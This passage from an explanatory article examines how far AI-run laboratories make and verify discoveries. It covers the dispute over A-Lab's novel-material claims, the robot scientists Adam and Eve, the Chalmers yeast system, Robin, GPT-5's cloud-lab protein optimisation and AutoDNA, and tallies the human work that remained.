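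Their main objection concerns disorder. Each element has its own positions in an ordered crystal, but in a disordered one, two or more elements share the same positions at random. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride, for example, can form a single crystal in which sodium and potassium are mixed in any proportion. The calculations behind the Materials Project require a definite atom in every position, so the database represents every compound as ordered. If chemists have made only the disordered version, the ordered one counts as a new prediction.

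Mg₃NiO₄, a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, shows how this can mislead. The predicted structure is a cube about 4.2 ångströms wide (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), with nickel at the corners and magnesium at the centre of each face. Layers parallel to a face would alternate between half nickel and all magnesium, so the pattern would repeat every 4.2 ångströms. Bragg's law puts the resulting peak at 2θ = 21.1° for X-rays with the common wavelength of 1.54 ångströms. If nickel and magnesium instead share their positions at random, every layer has the same average composition, so the pattern repeats every 2.1 ångströms and this peak disappears.

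The measured pattern had no such peak. The cube was 4.203 ångströms wide, compared with 4.214 for pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. That is about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide, which matches the proportion of nickel in the recipe. The powder therefore contained the right elements in the right amounts, but Leeman and colleagues identify it as a disordered mixture that chemists have studied for many years.

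In other cases, A-Lab's X-ray data could not show whether the atoms were ordered. A-Lab reported a compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen in which tin and antimony occupy separate positions. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony has 51, so the ordered and disordered versions produce nearly the same X-ray pattern. Chemists had already reported the disordered version in the 1980s. For a compound of magnesium, vanadium, copper and oxygen, a peak at 9.3° would have revealed the order, but A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

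Leeman and colleagues examined 43 products. They treated 36 as A-Lab's claimed successes, including two that people had reground and reheated by hand. The other seven were partial successes, with less than 50% of the target. Among the 36 they found four kinds of error, and many products had more than one:

- For 18 products, the calculated pattern matched so poorly that it was no evidence for the compound.
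- For 8, the structure used in the analysis differed from the predicted one, in several cases because the researchers had replaced an ordered structure with a disordered one.
- For 24, nothing showed that the elements were ordered, and a disordered version was already known.
- For 3, chemists had already reported the predicted compound itself.

One of the poor matches was Ba₂ZrSnO₆, a compound of barium, zirconium, tin and oxygen. A-Lab's analysis left several peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with two known barium compounds and two of the starting powders, tin oxide and zirconium oxide, which had apparently not fully reacted.

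By their count, A-Lab had correctly made three of its 58 targets, or 5%. Other chemists had reported all three between 2021 and 2023. The X-ray evidence was convincing for only one, CaFe₂P₂O₉, whose yield ARROWS3 had raised by avoiding unhelpful intermediates.

A-Lab's critics did not have the original measurements, so they reconstructed them from the published graphs, which reduced the quality of the data and weakened their own analysis. They did not claim that their alternative explanations were final. They argued that anyone who claims a new material must show that it explains the data better than known materials do, and that A-Lab's builders had looked mainly for confirmation.

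### The reply and the correction

According to Leeman and colleagues, the Berkeley group conceded that A-Lab's work fell short of human standards, but maintained that the system could quickly show that a substance can be made, after which chemists could improve the synthesis and study the product. The group also explained that "new" had meant new to A-Lab. Leeman and colleagues rejected the first point because the data did not prove that most of the substances had formed, and the second because the paper's title and abstract had promised novel materials.

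In *Author Correction*, published by *Nature* in 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledge that readers could misinterpret the claims of novelty. They explain that the materials were new to the prediction platform but not necessarily to science. They removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because they had included it in the training data by mistake. Leeman and colleagues had identified it as a disordered crystal described in 1970. Szymanski's group re-analysed the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirming 36 and judging four inconclusive because known compounds could produce similar patterns. Reviewers for the journal checked the new analysis.

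| | As published in 2023 | As corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Compounds made | 41 | 36 |
| Inconclusive | None listed | 4 |
| Not made | 17 | 17 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |
| Recipes tested | 355 | 353 |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% | 30% |

(A summary line in an online copy of the corrected paper still gives 41 novel compounds from 58 targets.)

One group of chemists accepts three compounds and the other accepts 36, partly because they define success differently. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. It also notes that many samples contain large amounts of by-products, and that chemists had already reported the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. Leeman and colleagues require the predicted arrangement of atoms, and they argue that disorder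 matters because it can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties.

The corrected analysis probably deserves more weight on whether a given compound is present in the powder, since it used the original measurements and went through review. According to that analysis, only a model that includes the target gives a satisfactory match in each of the 36 cases. The critics were largely right about novelty, and the new title and wording reflect their objection. The correction handles the objection about disorder mainly by adopting a definition of success under which disorder does not matter, rather than by answering it.

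A-Lab still made powders from a list of predicted compounds at a rate of about two successful targets a day, and its failures exposed errors in the database. For instance, every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced a simpler compound, LaMnO₃. According to the calculations, LaMnO₃ is highly unstable, but chemists have often made it, so the prediction for La₅Mn₅O₁₆ was probably wrong as well.

Eleven of the 17 failures involved reactions that were too slow. When people reground and reheated the samples, two more targets formed, including the disputed Mg₃NiO₄. A-Lab's software could not choose that treatment because its search space did not include regrinding.

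### Why a better measurement is easier to trust than a new substance

When a laboratory claims a brighter material, the evidence is the brightness reading. The same instrument measured the earlier samples, so a constant error affects them all and the ranking may still be correct. Each round also tests the conclusions of the last, because the laboratory measures what the software predicted. Anyone with the recipe and a suitable instrument can repeat the comparison.

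To claim a new substance, a laboratory must first identify what it made and then show that nobody had made it before. The automated loop of experiments does not by itself test either claim. A-Lab tried to increase the percentage of the target material in the powder, but it calculated that percentage from its X-ray analysis. If the analysis identified the wrong structure, the measured yield was wrong too, and further experiments judged by the same analysis could repeat the mistake.

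The problem is older than A-Lab. In *Author Correction*, Granda, Donina and colleagues (2019) amended their *Nature* paper about a robot that used machine learning to search for new chemical reactions, because they had misidentified one of the compounds.

Measurements can also be misleading, as the dye-mixing robots showed. Many laboratories optimise a substitute for the property they care about. *Self-Driving Laboratories for Development of New Functional Materials and Optimizing Known Reactions* describes Ada, a robot that makes thin films for solar cells. Ada measures each film's electrical conductance and absorption of light, then calculates a "pseudomobility" as a substitute for how easily positive charge moves through the film. It uses that number to choose the next film. An improvement in the number is easy to confirm, but someone still has to test whether it leads to a better solar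 cell.

Li uses "claim drift" to mean moving from a conclusion the evidence supports to a stronger one it does not. In A-Lab's case, "the software detected the target" became "the laboratory discovered a novel material".

Independent confirmation of these results is limited. The groups at Liverpool, MIT and North Carolina State measured their reported improvements themselves, and the laser collaboration ran its own device test. Among A-Lab's claims, CaFe₂P₂O₉ has the clearest outside support, because other chemists had made it independently and even the critics accept A-Lab's X-ray evidence for it.

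Leeman and colleagues cite a less favourable result from Yamamoto and colleagues, who studied Ba₆Na₂Ta₂V₂O₁₇, a compound that A-Lab had reported making. The compound exists, and earlier work had mentioned it without determining its structure. Yamamoto and colleagues determined the structure and found that the atomic layers were stacked differently than in the predicted structure A-Lab had used.

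## Can an AI system form and test its own hypotheses?

Scientists choose a question, a hypothesis and an experiment. A brewer whose yeast keeps dying makes the same three choices when she decides to investigate the deaths, guesses that the yeast lacks a nutrient, and plans to add that nutrient to half of the vats. The laboratories that searched for better catalysts and brighter crystals automated only the choice of experiment. A few other systems also form hypotheses, and the first of them studied yeast.

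### Adam and the orphan enzymes

An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a particular chemical reaction, and a gene carries the instructions for making it. Biologists sometimes know that an organism has an enzyme but not which gene encodes it. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* calls these "locally orphan enzymes". King's group commissioned Adam at the end of 2005 to find the missing genes in baker's yeast.

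Adam worked in five steps:

1. It started with a model of yeast metabolism written as logical statements about which gene encodes which enzyme and which compounds each enzyme converts. *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions* gives the model's size as 1,200 genes. From such statements, a program can deduce whether a cell can make everything it needs from a given set of nutrients.
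2. For each orphan enzyme, it used a database of known genes and enzymes to search for yeast genes with a similar sequence. Each good match became a candidate.
3. It deduced what should happen if a candidate was right. Yeast without that gene should lack the enzyme, and should therefore grow differently when it receives compounds involved in the reaction.
4. Its robots grew the yeast and measured the growth.
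5. It compared the growth with the predictions and revised the probability of each hypothesis.

The second step is an example of abduction, which means reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it. King writes the requirement as

Theory ∧ Hypothesis ⊨ Observation

The theory and the hypothesis together must logically imply the observation. For Adam, the theory was the model of metabolism, the observation was that yeast carries out a certain reaction, and the hypothesis was that a particular gene encodes the enzyme responsible. Several genes may meet this condition, so choosing between them requires an experiment.

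An earlier version of the system, described in *Using a logical model to predict the growth of yeast*, chose the experiment most likely to refute the largest number of hypotheses. Suppose that there are eight equally likely candidates and exactly one is right. If each test can split the remaining candidates in half, three tests will identify the right one. Testing them one at a time would take 4.4 tests on average. King's general version also counts the cost of each experiment:

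V(H) = minₑ [c(e) + Σₒ P(o | e, H) V(H′)]

V(H) is the expected cost of settling a set of hypotheses H, c(e) is the cost of experiment e, o is a possible outcome, and H′ is the updated set after that outcome. Finding the exact cheapest plan is impractical for large sets, so programs usually approximate it, for instance by looking only one experiment ahead. Unlike in Bayesian optimisation, a yeast culture that fails to grow is as useful under this rule as one that thrives, provided that the hypotheses predicted different outcomes.

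In a 2004 trial on a single pathway whose genes biologists already understood, this way of choosing experiments clearly beat random selection. According to King, it was also competitive with human choices.

In 2009, King and colleagues reported in *Science* that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 orphan enzymes. Its growth measurements supported 12 hypotheses that had no earlier evidence. Growth is indirect evidence, because losing a gene can slow a cell's growth for many reasons, so the researchers checked one case by hand. Adam had linked three genes to an enzyme that yeast uses to make lysine, an amino acid. The researchers purified the proteins these genes encode, and laboratory tests confirmed Adam's conclusions.

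They also searched the literature and found strong existing evidence for six of the 20 hypotheses. Those enzymes had looked like orphans only because Adam's database was incomplete. The six cases show that the method can reach correct answers, but they were not discoveries. A-Lab's builders later had the same problem when a database listed known compounds as predictions.

King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously, and the purified proteins support that claim better than most such claims are supported. But the knowledge was of a simple kind. *Representation of research hypotheses* describes most biomedical discoveries as factual, such as "gene G has function A". A program can generate hypotheses of this form by pairing genes with functions. Adam could not have proposed a kind of process its model had no term for.

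### Eve and the turn to screening

King's second machine, Eve, looks for drugs. People prepare a biological assay (a standard test of a substance's effect), and Eve uses it to test compounds, selecting the next ones based on the results. Eve needs no hypothesis about why a compound works, so King regards it as the ancestor of self-driving laboratories and Adam as the ancestor of AI scientists.

Researchers have also used Eve to test other people's hypotheses. In a semi-automated project, two teams tested claims from the cancer literature by running experiments on breast-cancer cells. King reports significant evidence that 43 of the claims were repeatable, meaning the same laboratory could get the result again. For 22, there was evidence that the result held when the team or conditions changed.

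### The Chalmers yeast system

King is also the senior author of *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026), which describes a newer project at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The project combines Adam's logic with a language model and some of Eve's equipment.

The researchers assembled a database of about 60,000 relations concerning yeast's genes, chemistry and traits. A program searched it for patterns and produced 735 logical rules, each describing a group of yeast strains with something in common. For example, one rule describes strains that are unusually sensitive to lithium.

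A second program compared the rules with existing measurements of amino acids in 4,678 strains, each lacking one gene. If strains that fit a rule tended to have unusually high or low levels of an amino acid, the program treated the pairing of that rule and amino acid as a hypothesis. For example, strains sensitive to lithium tended to have little arginine, so the system predicted that adding arginine would protect yeast against lithium. This procedure gave 1,933 hypotheses involving 16 amino acids.

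The system used its language model, GPT-4o, only after the hypotheses had been generated. The model wrote several plans for testing each hypothesis, a second agent chose the best plan, and a third converted it into a file that the laboratory's software could read. If the file failed an automatic check, the third agent rewrote it, up to three times. Robots then mixed the liquids, grew the yeast for 20 hours and prepared samples for a mass spectrometer, which identified the compounds inside the cells.

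To find out whether an amino acid changed the effect of a stress, the system fitted a formula that is essentially

ln A = β₀ + β₁T + β₂c + β₃Tc

A is the total growth, T is 1 if the stress is present and 0 if not, and c is the dose of the amino acid. The last coefficient, β₃, measures whether the stress and the amino acid together do more or less than their separate effects would predict. Caffeine alone cut growth by 53.4%, and arginine alone cut it by 2.5% per millimolar (a unit of concentration). If the effects were independent, yeast with caffeine and one millimolar of arginine would grow 45% as much as untreated yeast. The interaction cut growth by a further 19.0%, to 37% of the untreated level.

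The system tested seven of the 1,933 hypotheses in this way, or 0.4%.

| Amino acid added | Stress | Effect on resistance, per millimolar | Did the prediction hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | Fell 19.0% | Yes |
| Glutamate | Spermine | Fell 4.6% | Partly: glutamate did not build up in the cells |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | Rose 9.5% | No, the effect was the opposite |
| Glutamine | Acetic acid | Fell 4.3% | No, the effect was the opposite |
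| Lysine | Concentrated sucrose | Rose 8.9% | No, the effect was the opposite |
| Arginine | Lithium | No clear effect | No |
| Proline | Lactic acid | No clear effect | No |

(For glutamate and formic acid, the summary table in the paper lists a fall instead of a rise, but the prediction fails either way.)

Each experiment included a different amino acid as a control, to test whether any amino acid would have had the same effect. Alanine also made caffeine more harmful, but by much less than arginine did. The results for formic and acetic acid were less specific, because the controls had effects at least as large.

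Only two of the seven predictions got the direction right, and three got it backwards. Seven predictions are too few to show whether the system's hypotheses are better than guesses. The experiments were still productive. Brunnsåker and colleagues consider several of the interactions new, including the one between arginine and caffeine, and lysine had a protective effect, contrary to the prediction.

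The system then used its own data to form another hypothesis. A program searched for compounds whose levels in acid-treated yeast correlated with better growth, and selected aminoadipate, the highest-ranked one that the laboratory had in stock. The follow-up experiment found a 7% interaction per millimolar in the predicted direction. Brunnsåker and colleagues describe this result as the first demonstration that aminoadipate protects yeast against formic acid.

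The 7% is the interaction between the two compounds, β₃, although The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments* presents it as an improvement in growth. Aminoadipate and formic acid are each highly toxic to yeast, so the figure may mean only that together they did less damage than expected. Brunnsåker and colleagues warn that the effect could reflect saturation, because once one compound has nearly stopped a cell's growth, the other can reduce it only slightly.

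The system tested a ninth hypothesis, that proline lowers resistance to formic acid, without a new experiment. Proline had been the control in the aminoadipate test, so the system found the relevant data in its own records, and the data did not support the hypothesis.

People prepared the stock solutions and reference samples, and sometimes carried plates between machines. They also transferred files between computers that had no network connection and reviewed every plan for safety. According to Brunnsåker and colleagues, the system needed no intellectual input from people beyond setting its scope and limits. But those limits greatly narrowed the hypotheses it could form. The researchers had decided that every hypothesis would link the level of an amino acid to a trait, and had restricted the database to traits that their equipment could measure. When they tried hypotheses that combined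 several conditions, the language models sometimes confused the direction of an effect.

### An equation for steering light

The light from an LED spreads in many directions, which is one reason devices such as barcode scanners use lasers instead. In 2023, physicists at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States announced a way to steer LED-like light using a metasurface, a sheet with a regular array of light-emitting structures smaller than the wavelength of light. A second light source, the pump, shines a pattern onto the sheet, and the changes in brightness across the pattern steer the light it emits. According to *Self-driving lab discovers principles for steering spontaneous emission* (2024), researchers lacked suitable models for predicting how irregular patterns would affect the light.

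The Sandia team connected three programs to the equipment. A generative model learned to describe each complicated pattern with a short list of numbers, which made the search space much smaller. An active-learning program chose a pattern, measured the result and used it to choose the next. The third program looked for an equation that fitted the data.

The laboratory ran 300 experiments in about five hours. Sandia National Laboratories' *Physicists employ AI labmates to supercharge LED light control* reports a fourfold improvement over the team's earlier results, but that figure applies only to the best angles. The average improvement across a 74-degree range was 2.2-fold.

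The equation made the result easier to understand by relating features of the pump pattern to how strongly the sheet directed its light. A physicist can compare such an equation with known theory, or use it to predict the effect of an untried pattern, but can rarely do either with the numbers inside a neural network. Prasad Iyer, one of the Sandia physicists, had worried that without this kind of check the laboratory might run endless meaningless experiments.

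An equation can fit data without explaining them. King distinguishes equations that summarise a regularity from those that describe the mechanism behind it. Balmer's formula, for instance, gave the wavelengths of light from hydrogen well before quantum mechanics explained them. The equation learner in Sandia's system supplies only a regularity by itself, although Sandia credits the system with a new way of thinking about light and matter.

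The system also did not test the equation the way Adam tested its hypotheses. In *AutoSciLab* (2024), which covers the same problem, the active-learning program was set to maximise directivity, the concentration of light in one direction. It therefore chose patterns that might steer light well rather than ones that might disprove an equation.

### Robin and its human hands

FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, built Robin, a group of language-model agents that search the literature and analyse data. Robin has no robots, so people carry out the experiments it proposes. It then analyses the results and updates its hypotheses. GPT-5 also recorded hypotheses in a notebook when it directed a cloud laboratory.

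FutureHouse applied Robin to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear debris, and it identified ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, as a candidate. It then suggested measuring gene activity in treated cells to find out how the drug worked. *Nature* published the work in May 2026, and AI Agent Store's *Weekly signal* (2026) reports that Robin produced all the hypotheses and data figures in the main text.

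Having people do the lab work widened the range of possible experiments. The Chalmers system can run only experiments its robots can handle, whereas a biologist can switch from a cell test to a gene-activity measurement without rebuilding the laboratory. But when people do the work, every round of experiments depends on their time and skill.

The evidence for ripasudil comes from cells, not patients, and Robin's developers stress that the drug still needs the usual pre-clinical and clinical testing. In a commentary quoted by Clinical Laboratory International, Elemento says that the successful hypotheses from Robin and Google's Co-Scientist, a similar system, largely recombined known facts, such as established drug mechanisms, and did not originate new biology. That is a fair description of ripasudil, though a new use for an old drug would still matter to patients.

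### Who chooses the question?

People chose the question for all five systems.

| System | Goal that people set | Who formed the hypothesis? | Who chose the experiment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Find the genes for yeast's orphan enzymes | The system | The system |
| Eve | Find compounds that do well in a prepared assay | The search needs none | The system |
| Chalmers | Relate amino acids to yeast's traits | The system, in a fixed form | The system, subject to a safety review |
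| Sandia | Steer light as strongly as possible | The system fitted an equation to the data | The system |
| Robin | Find a treatment for an eye disease | The system | The system proposed it and people ran it |

Some goals were more open than others. Sandia's system was given a number to maximise, while Robin was given a disease and chose the biological approach itself. But none of the systems chose yeast, light or blindness as its subject.

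King nevertheless believes that progress is ahead of the schedule set by the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims to produce AI systems by 2050 that can make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize with little human help. He argues that machines can already perform the individual parts of science and that the main remaining problem is integrating them. He also points to mathematics, where in 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture by Paul Erdős. The model found a construction that experts had missed, but it was working on a question Erdős had posed.

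In a 2009 letter to *Science*, soon after Adam's results appeared, the physicists Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams accepted that machines might contribute to normal science, which works within accepted theories, but saw no way for them to bring about a scientific revolution. King's survey, by contrast, treats scientific ability as a continuum from routine work to the transformation of a field, and holds that AI systems could occupy any part of it. That is possible, but the yeast systems have not moved far along this continuum. In 2009 Adam matched genes with enzymes, and in 2026 the Chalmers system matched amino acids with traits. The Chalmers system draws on more data and measures far more, but its hypotheses, like Adam's, follow a template that people designed.

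King is more cautious in his survey than in his remark about the schedule. He writes that existing systems rarely decide for themselves which problems are important, and that people are still better at noticing when a problem is badly framed. He expects this to change. A machine could look for questions where published papers contradict one another, or where a trusted model keeps making poor predictions. It could also estimate how many other uncertainties an answer would resolve.

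Such estimates could help a machine choose between two questions about yeast, but they would not determine whether a laboratory should study yeast or malaria. King regards that choice as political and ethical, and thinks people should keep making it even if machines become able to. He told The Brighter Side of News that human scientists remain "essential for defining research priorities". So an AI system could eventually generate all the questions within a field while people still decide which fields to fund.

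## How much human work remains when a language model runs the laboratory?

Once people have chosen a goal, a language model can plan the experiments and robots can run them. Coscientist, an early system of this kind from Carnegie Mellon University, appeared in *Nature* in December 2023, according to R&D World. *ChemWorld* (2026) describes it as connecting a language model's reasoning to chemistry tools, automated equipment and cloud laboratories. Two much larger projects followed in 2026. In one, GPT-5 directed a cloud laboratory in Boston for six months. In the other, AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai, carried out DNA experiments from typed requests. Both teams reported that people did little beyond handling supplies, but the details of both projects show that people did a good deal more.

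### GPT-5 in a cloud laboratory

In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that builds automated laboratories, announced that GPT-5 had cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the project in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. It used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells. Technicians break open bacteria and extract the machinery that cells use to build proteins. They then add DNA with the gene for the desired protein, along with salts, building blocks and a source of energy. The test protein glows green, so its brightness shows how much has formed.

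People set the goal, which was the lowest specific cost:

specific cost = cost of a litre of mixture / grams of protein from that litre

A recipe can therefore improve by being cheaper or by making more protein. The search ran as a loop:

1. GPT-5 designed plates of small wells. Each plate held 78 recipes in four copies each, plus control samples.
2. A validation program rejected designs that the laboratory could not run.
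3. Ginkgo's software turned each remaining design into commands, and robots mixed the ingredients, kept the plates warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow.
4. Another program sent the results back to GPT-5, which analysed them, wrote a notebook entry with new hypotheses, and designed more plates.

The fourth step took about an hour per cycle, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

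The validation program checked each design's plate layout, number of replicates, and controls, and whether every ingredient was in stock and in a volume the robots could dispense. Not every design passed, so the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as they needed. The team ran 480 plates and found serious design errors in only two. In the first, GPT-5 had overridden the fixed volume of a required ingredient to make room for others, and the wells received too much liquid. Scientific American seems to describe the same incident, reporting that GPT-5 had set the amount of water to a negative number and that the technicians ran the plate anyway at a larger volume. In the second plate, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in every well, and no protein formed.

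The error rate of 0.4%, or two plates in 480, is for GPT-5 and the validation program together. GPT-5 made other mistakes that the program caught. People wrote the program and extended it after the first faulty plate.

A valid design can still be a poor experiment, so the team also tried ranking the designs. In the first three rounds, a second language model, acting as a senior scientist, criticised them. In the next two rounds, the team selected designs at random, and in the last, it graded GPT-5's reasoning against criteria written by human experts. Smith and colleagues could not establish that the second model's criticism helped. Some of the best recipes came from designs with low scores, and costs also fell in the rounds without scoring.

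### What people changed between rounds

The search had six rounds, which the paper numbers from 0 to 5.

| Round | Plates | Different recipes | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | Reformulated several stock solutions |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | No change reported |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had requested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Changed the DNA and the cell extract, and gave GPT-5 a rival preprint, internet access, a computer and more detailed data |
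| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | No major change reported |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Introduced the experts' grading criteria |

In the first round, GPT-5 reported that copies of the same recipe often gave very different results. On some plates the typical spread was more than 40% of the average. GPT-5 could not fix the problem, so Ginkgo's staff diluted some stock solutions to let the robots dispense them more accurately, changed others that were leaving solid particles, and tested the new versions by hand. The typical spread then fell to 17%. Without these changes, GPT-5 would have been choosing recipes from much noisier data.

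GPT-5's notebooks also contained so many requests for new ingredients that the team had it rank them. People then bought the ones they could find for sale. Most of the enzymes it requested were unavailable, so they stayed out of the search space. These requests are good evidence of GPT-5's own contribution. It had identified one group of building blocks as a major expense and suggested cheaper substitutes, several of which later appeared in the best recipes. It did so before seeing the rival preprint by Olsen and colleagues, which included some of the same substitutions.

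The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, after people had changed several things at once. They had switched DNA templates, improved the preparation of the cell extract, and given GPT-5 a preprint describing the best recipe published so far. GPT-5 could now also search the literature, run its own analyses and see details such as dispensing errors. Smith and colleagues attribute the improvement to the combination of these changes. The paper reports no test of an old recipe with the new DNA and extract, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from better materials.

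### How much of the saving came from GPT-5?

The best recipe cost US$422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for Olsen's, excluding labour and equipment. Smith and colleagues calculated the $698 from the cost of $1,676 per litre and output of 2.4 grams per litre in Olsen's paper, and did not report running Olsen's recipe in their own laboratory. They used the same ingredient prices, which makes the costs comparable, but a difference in output could come from the extract, the DNA or the handling as well as the recipe.

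The new recipe made 3.04 grams per litre, so a litre of the mixture cost about $1,283. The cost per gram would have fallen to about $535 if only the price of the mixture had changed, and to about $551 if only the output had changed, so the two effects contributed almost equally.

Most of the saving per litre probably had little to do with GPT-5's choices. Extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of Olsen's mixture, and the other ingredients cost about $144 per litre. The new mixture was $393 per litre cheaper, so at least $249 of the saving came from extract and DNA. The new recipe used a sixth less extract and about two-fifths less DNA than Olsen's. But in Ginkgo's standard procedure, the robots put the same amount of both into every well, and GPT-5 chose what went into the remaining space.

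GPT-5 deserves more credit for the higher output. Using less extract saves money only if the mixture still works, and GPT-5's recipes made more protein with less of the expensive material. Costs also fell in the fifth round and output rose in the sixth, with no reported change to the DNA or the extract. But the experiment did not compare GPT-5 with another method. A Bayesian optimiser with the same ingredients, robots and number of plates might have done worse, equally well or better.

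People also ran the tests behind the headline figure. The robots used shallow wells, where less oxygen reaches the mixture, while Olsen's figure came from small tubes. For a fair comparison, staff selected promising recipes and tested them in tubes by hand. The $422 recipe made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the robots' plates, barely more than the 0.25 that Smith and colleagues estimated for Olsen's recipe from a published graph. Another recipe, which cost slightly more at $430 per gram, made just as much protein in tubes and 0.72 grams per litre in the plates, although the plate result varied widely between replicates.

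The team also tried one of the recipes on twelve other proteins. A sensitive test detected nine of them, and six of those formed in large enough amounts to show up in a standard laboratory check. Michael Jewett of Stanford University, whose laboratory set the benchmark, told Scientific American that the result was "a pretty big deal". All the authors are current or former employees of the two companies, which paid for the work.

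The paper gives two counts of its experiments and does not explain the difference. Its results section reports 29,527 different recipes on 480 plates, while its discussion reports 36,000 on more than 580. The larger recipe count could include repeats, since 480 full plates have room for 37,440 recipes, but that would not account for the extra hundred plates. The smaller count is easier to check because the paper breaks it down by round. The plates in that breakdown add up to exactly 480, but the recipes add up to only 28,008. Scientific American used the larger recipe count and put the duration at two months, but the paper gives six months for the whole project and two for the last three rounds.

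### AutoDNA

GPT-5 worked on one problem with a procedure that Ginkgo's staff had written, whereas AutoDNA, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, also writes the procedures. A user types a request, and a group of language-model agents plans and runs the experiment on more than 20 types of instrument. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026) reported that *Nature* published the work on 4 November 2026. An earlier version, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), explains the design in detail.

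The early version had six agents. A planner designed the experiment, helped by one agent that searched the literature and another that tracked the reagents in stock. A programming agent wrote the code for the instruments, and an execution agent scheduled the work, ran it and returned the results. If the results fell short of the request, the sixth agent proposed ways to improve them.

Instruments from different manufacturers need different commands, so the programming agent read the manuals and described each machine as a few "atomic services". For a thermal cycler, which heats and cools samples, one service sets the temperature and another starts the reaction. When Wu and colleagues withheld these descriptions, the agent wrote only general pseudocode that no instrument could run. With them, it wrote working code and added a command the request had not mentioned, to close the tubes before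 heating.

AutoDNA also tests its code in a simulation that tracks liquid volumes and the position of each container. The simulation caught one program that would have measured a sample before a robot had put it in the instrument, according to a commentary by James Zou of Stanford, as summarised in the Chinese news report *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (新浪网, 2026).

The *Nature* paper has four main demonstrations, listed in Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026):

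- AutoDNA improved a method of building DNA strands with enzymes until it matched the yield that human experts had reached. Each step succeeded 97.8% of the time on average.
- It ran several procedures at once, 3.2 times faster than before.
- It stored a sentence in DNA and recovered it exactly.
- It identified and confirmed a cancer mutation, known as KRAS G13D, in a clinical sample.

The first demonstration is the closest to research. A strand of DNA is a chain of four chemical letters, and the method adds one letter at a time. If each addition succeeds with probability p, the share of strands with all n letters correct is

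pⁿ

At 97.8%, about 84% of eight-letter strands would be complete, but only 11% of 100-letter strands. Small improvements in p therefore greatly increase the share of long strands that are complete.

In the 2025 version, the agents raised the yield from 93.0% to 98.0% in a few rounds by changing a washing solution, adding a detergent and adjusting concentrations. They then tried to shorten the reaction, but stopped when the yield dropped slightly. Without the list of variables that people supply in ordinary Bayesian optimisation, the agents defined part of the search space themselves. They could still use only the instruments in the laboratory, and the planner discarded any procedure that needed a reagent not in stock. Human scientists had already published the target yield, so it was known to be achievable, and the agents could look for advice in the literature.

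The speedup depends on which experiments the laboratory runs. In the 2025 version, AutoDNA merged one user's similar procedures and finished 3.6 times faster than when running them in sequence. When three users wanted different experiments, the total time fell only from 472.7 to 303.9 minutes, a factor of about 1.6.

The storage demonstration was the longest. AutoDNA translated a 46-character sentence into DNA letters, built 78 short strands, stored them, read them back and decoded the result. According to 新浪网, this took 11,382 instrument operations over about 203.5 hours, or eight and a half days. The 2025 version gives 9,365 operations and 162.9 hours. Because the sentence was so short, the run was a test of coordination rather than a practical way to store data. The cancer test was also probably a check against a known answer, since Freedom Bunker describes the mutation as clinically detected.

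The "two chores" in Freedom Bunker's title are restocking reagents and servicing the equipment. Wu and colleagues mention only restocking as an exception to the autonomy of their storage run, and 新浪网 adds that people cleared away waste. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, found in the *Nature* paper that people also built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, helped after a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. 中村 (2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, points out that AutoDNA performed particular experiments in a facility that people had prepared for them.

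### How reliable are the instructions?

AutoDNA's demonstrations show that a language model can get a long experiment right, but they don't show how often it would make mistakes on a new one. The review *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) describes a shift in the field from asking whether a language model can operate a robot to asking whether the whole system can catch its errors in time. AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, is a direct test of the second question. It converts a scientist's description of an experiment into a program for one commercial laboratory robot.

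The researchers gave AutoLabs five experiments of increasing difficulty and compared 20 arrangements of its agents, running each one ten times. In the final version, the instructions for the first four experiments always loaded into the robot's software, and those for the fifth loaded with occasional problems. But the robot fully executed only two of the five experiments, according to R&D World.

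AutoLabs has a language model check each program before the robot receives it. Giving the model a checklist of likely faults made the steps more accurate. Without the checklist, the model was better at finding wrong amounts of chemicals but sometimes added unnecessary steps, such as adding extra water. Looking up earlier procedures improved the results in one setup and made them worse in another.

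Human help made AutoLabs' programs more reliable only when the person knew the work. An expert engineer's help improved the programs considerably, though the engineer still missed some errors, including a misplaced delay that ruined a timed experiment. When people without that expertise answered AutoLabs' questions, the programs were less accurate than when AutoLabs made its own assumptions. This evidence comes from one laboratory and one robot, so the results could differ elsewhere.

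### Counting the human work

The table divides the two larger projects into the seven tasks.

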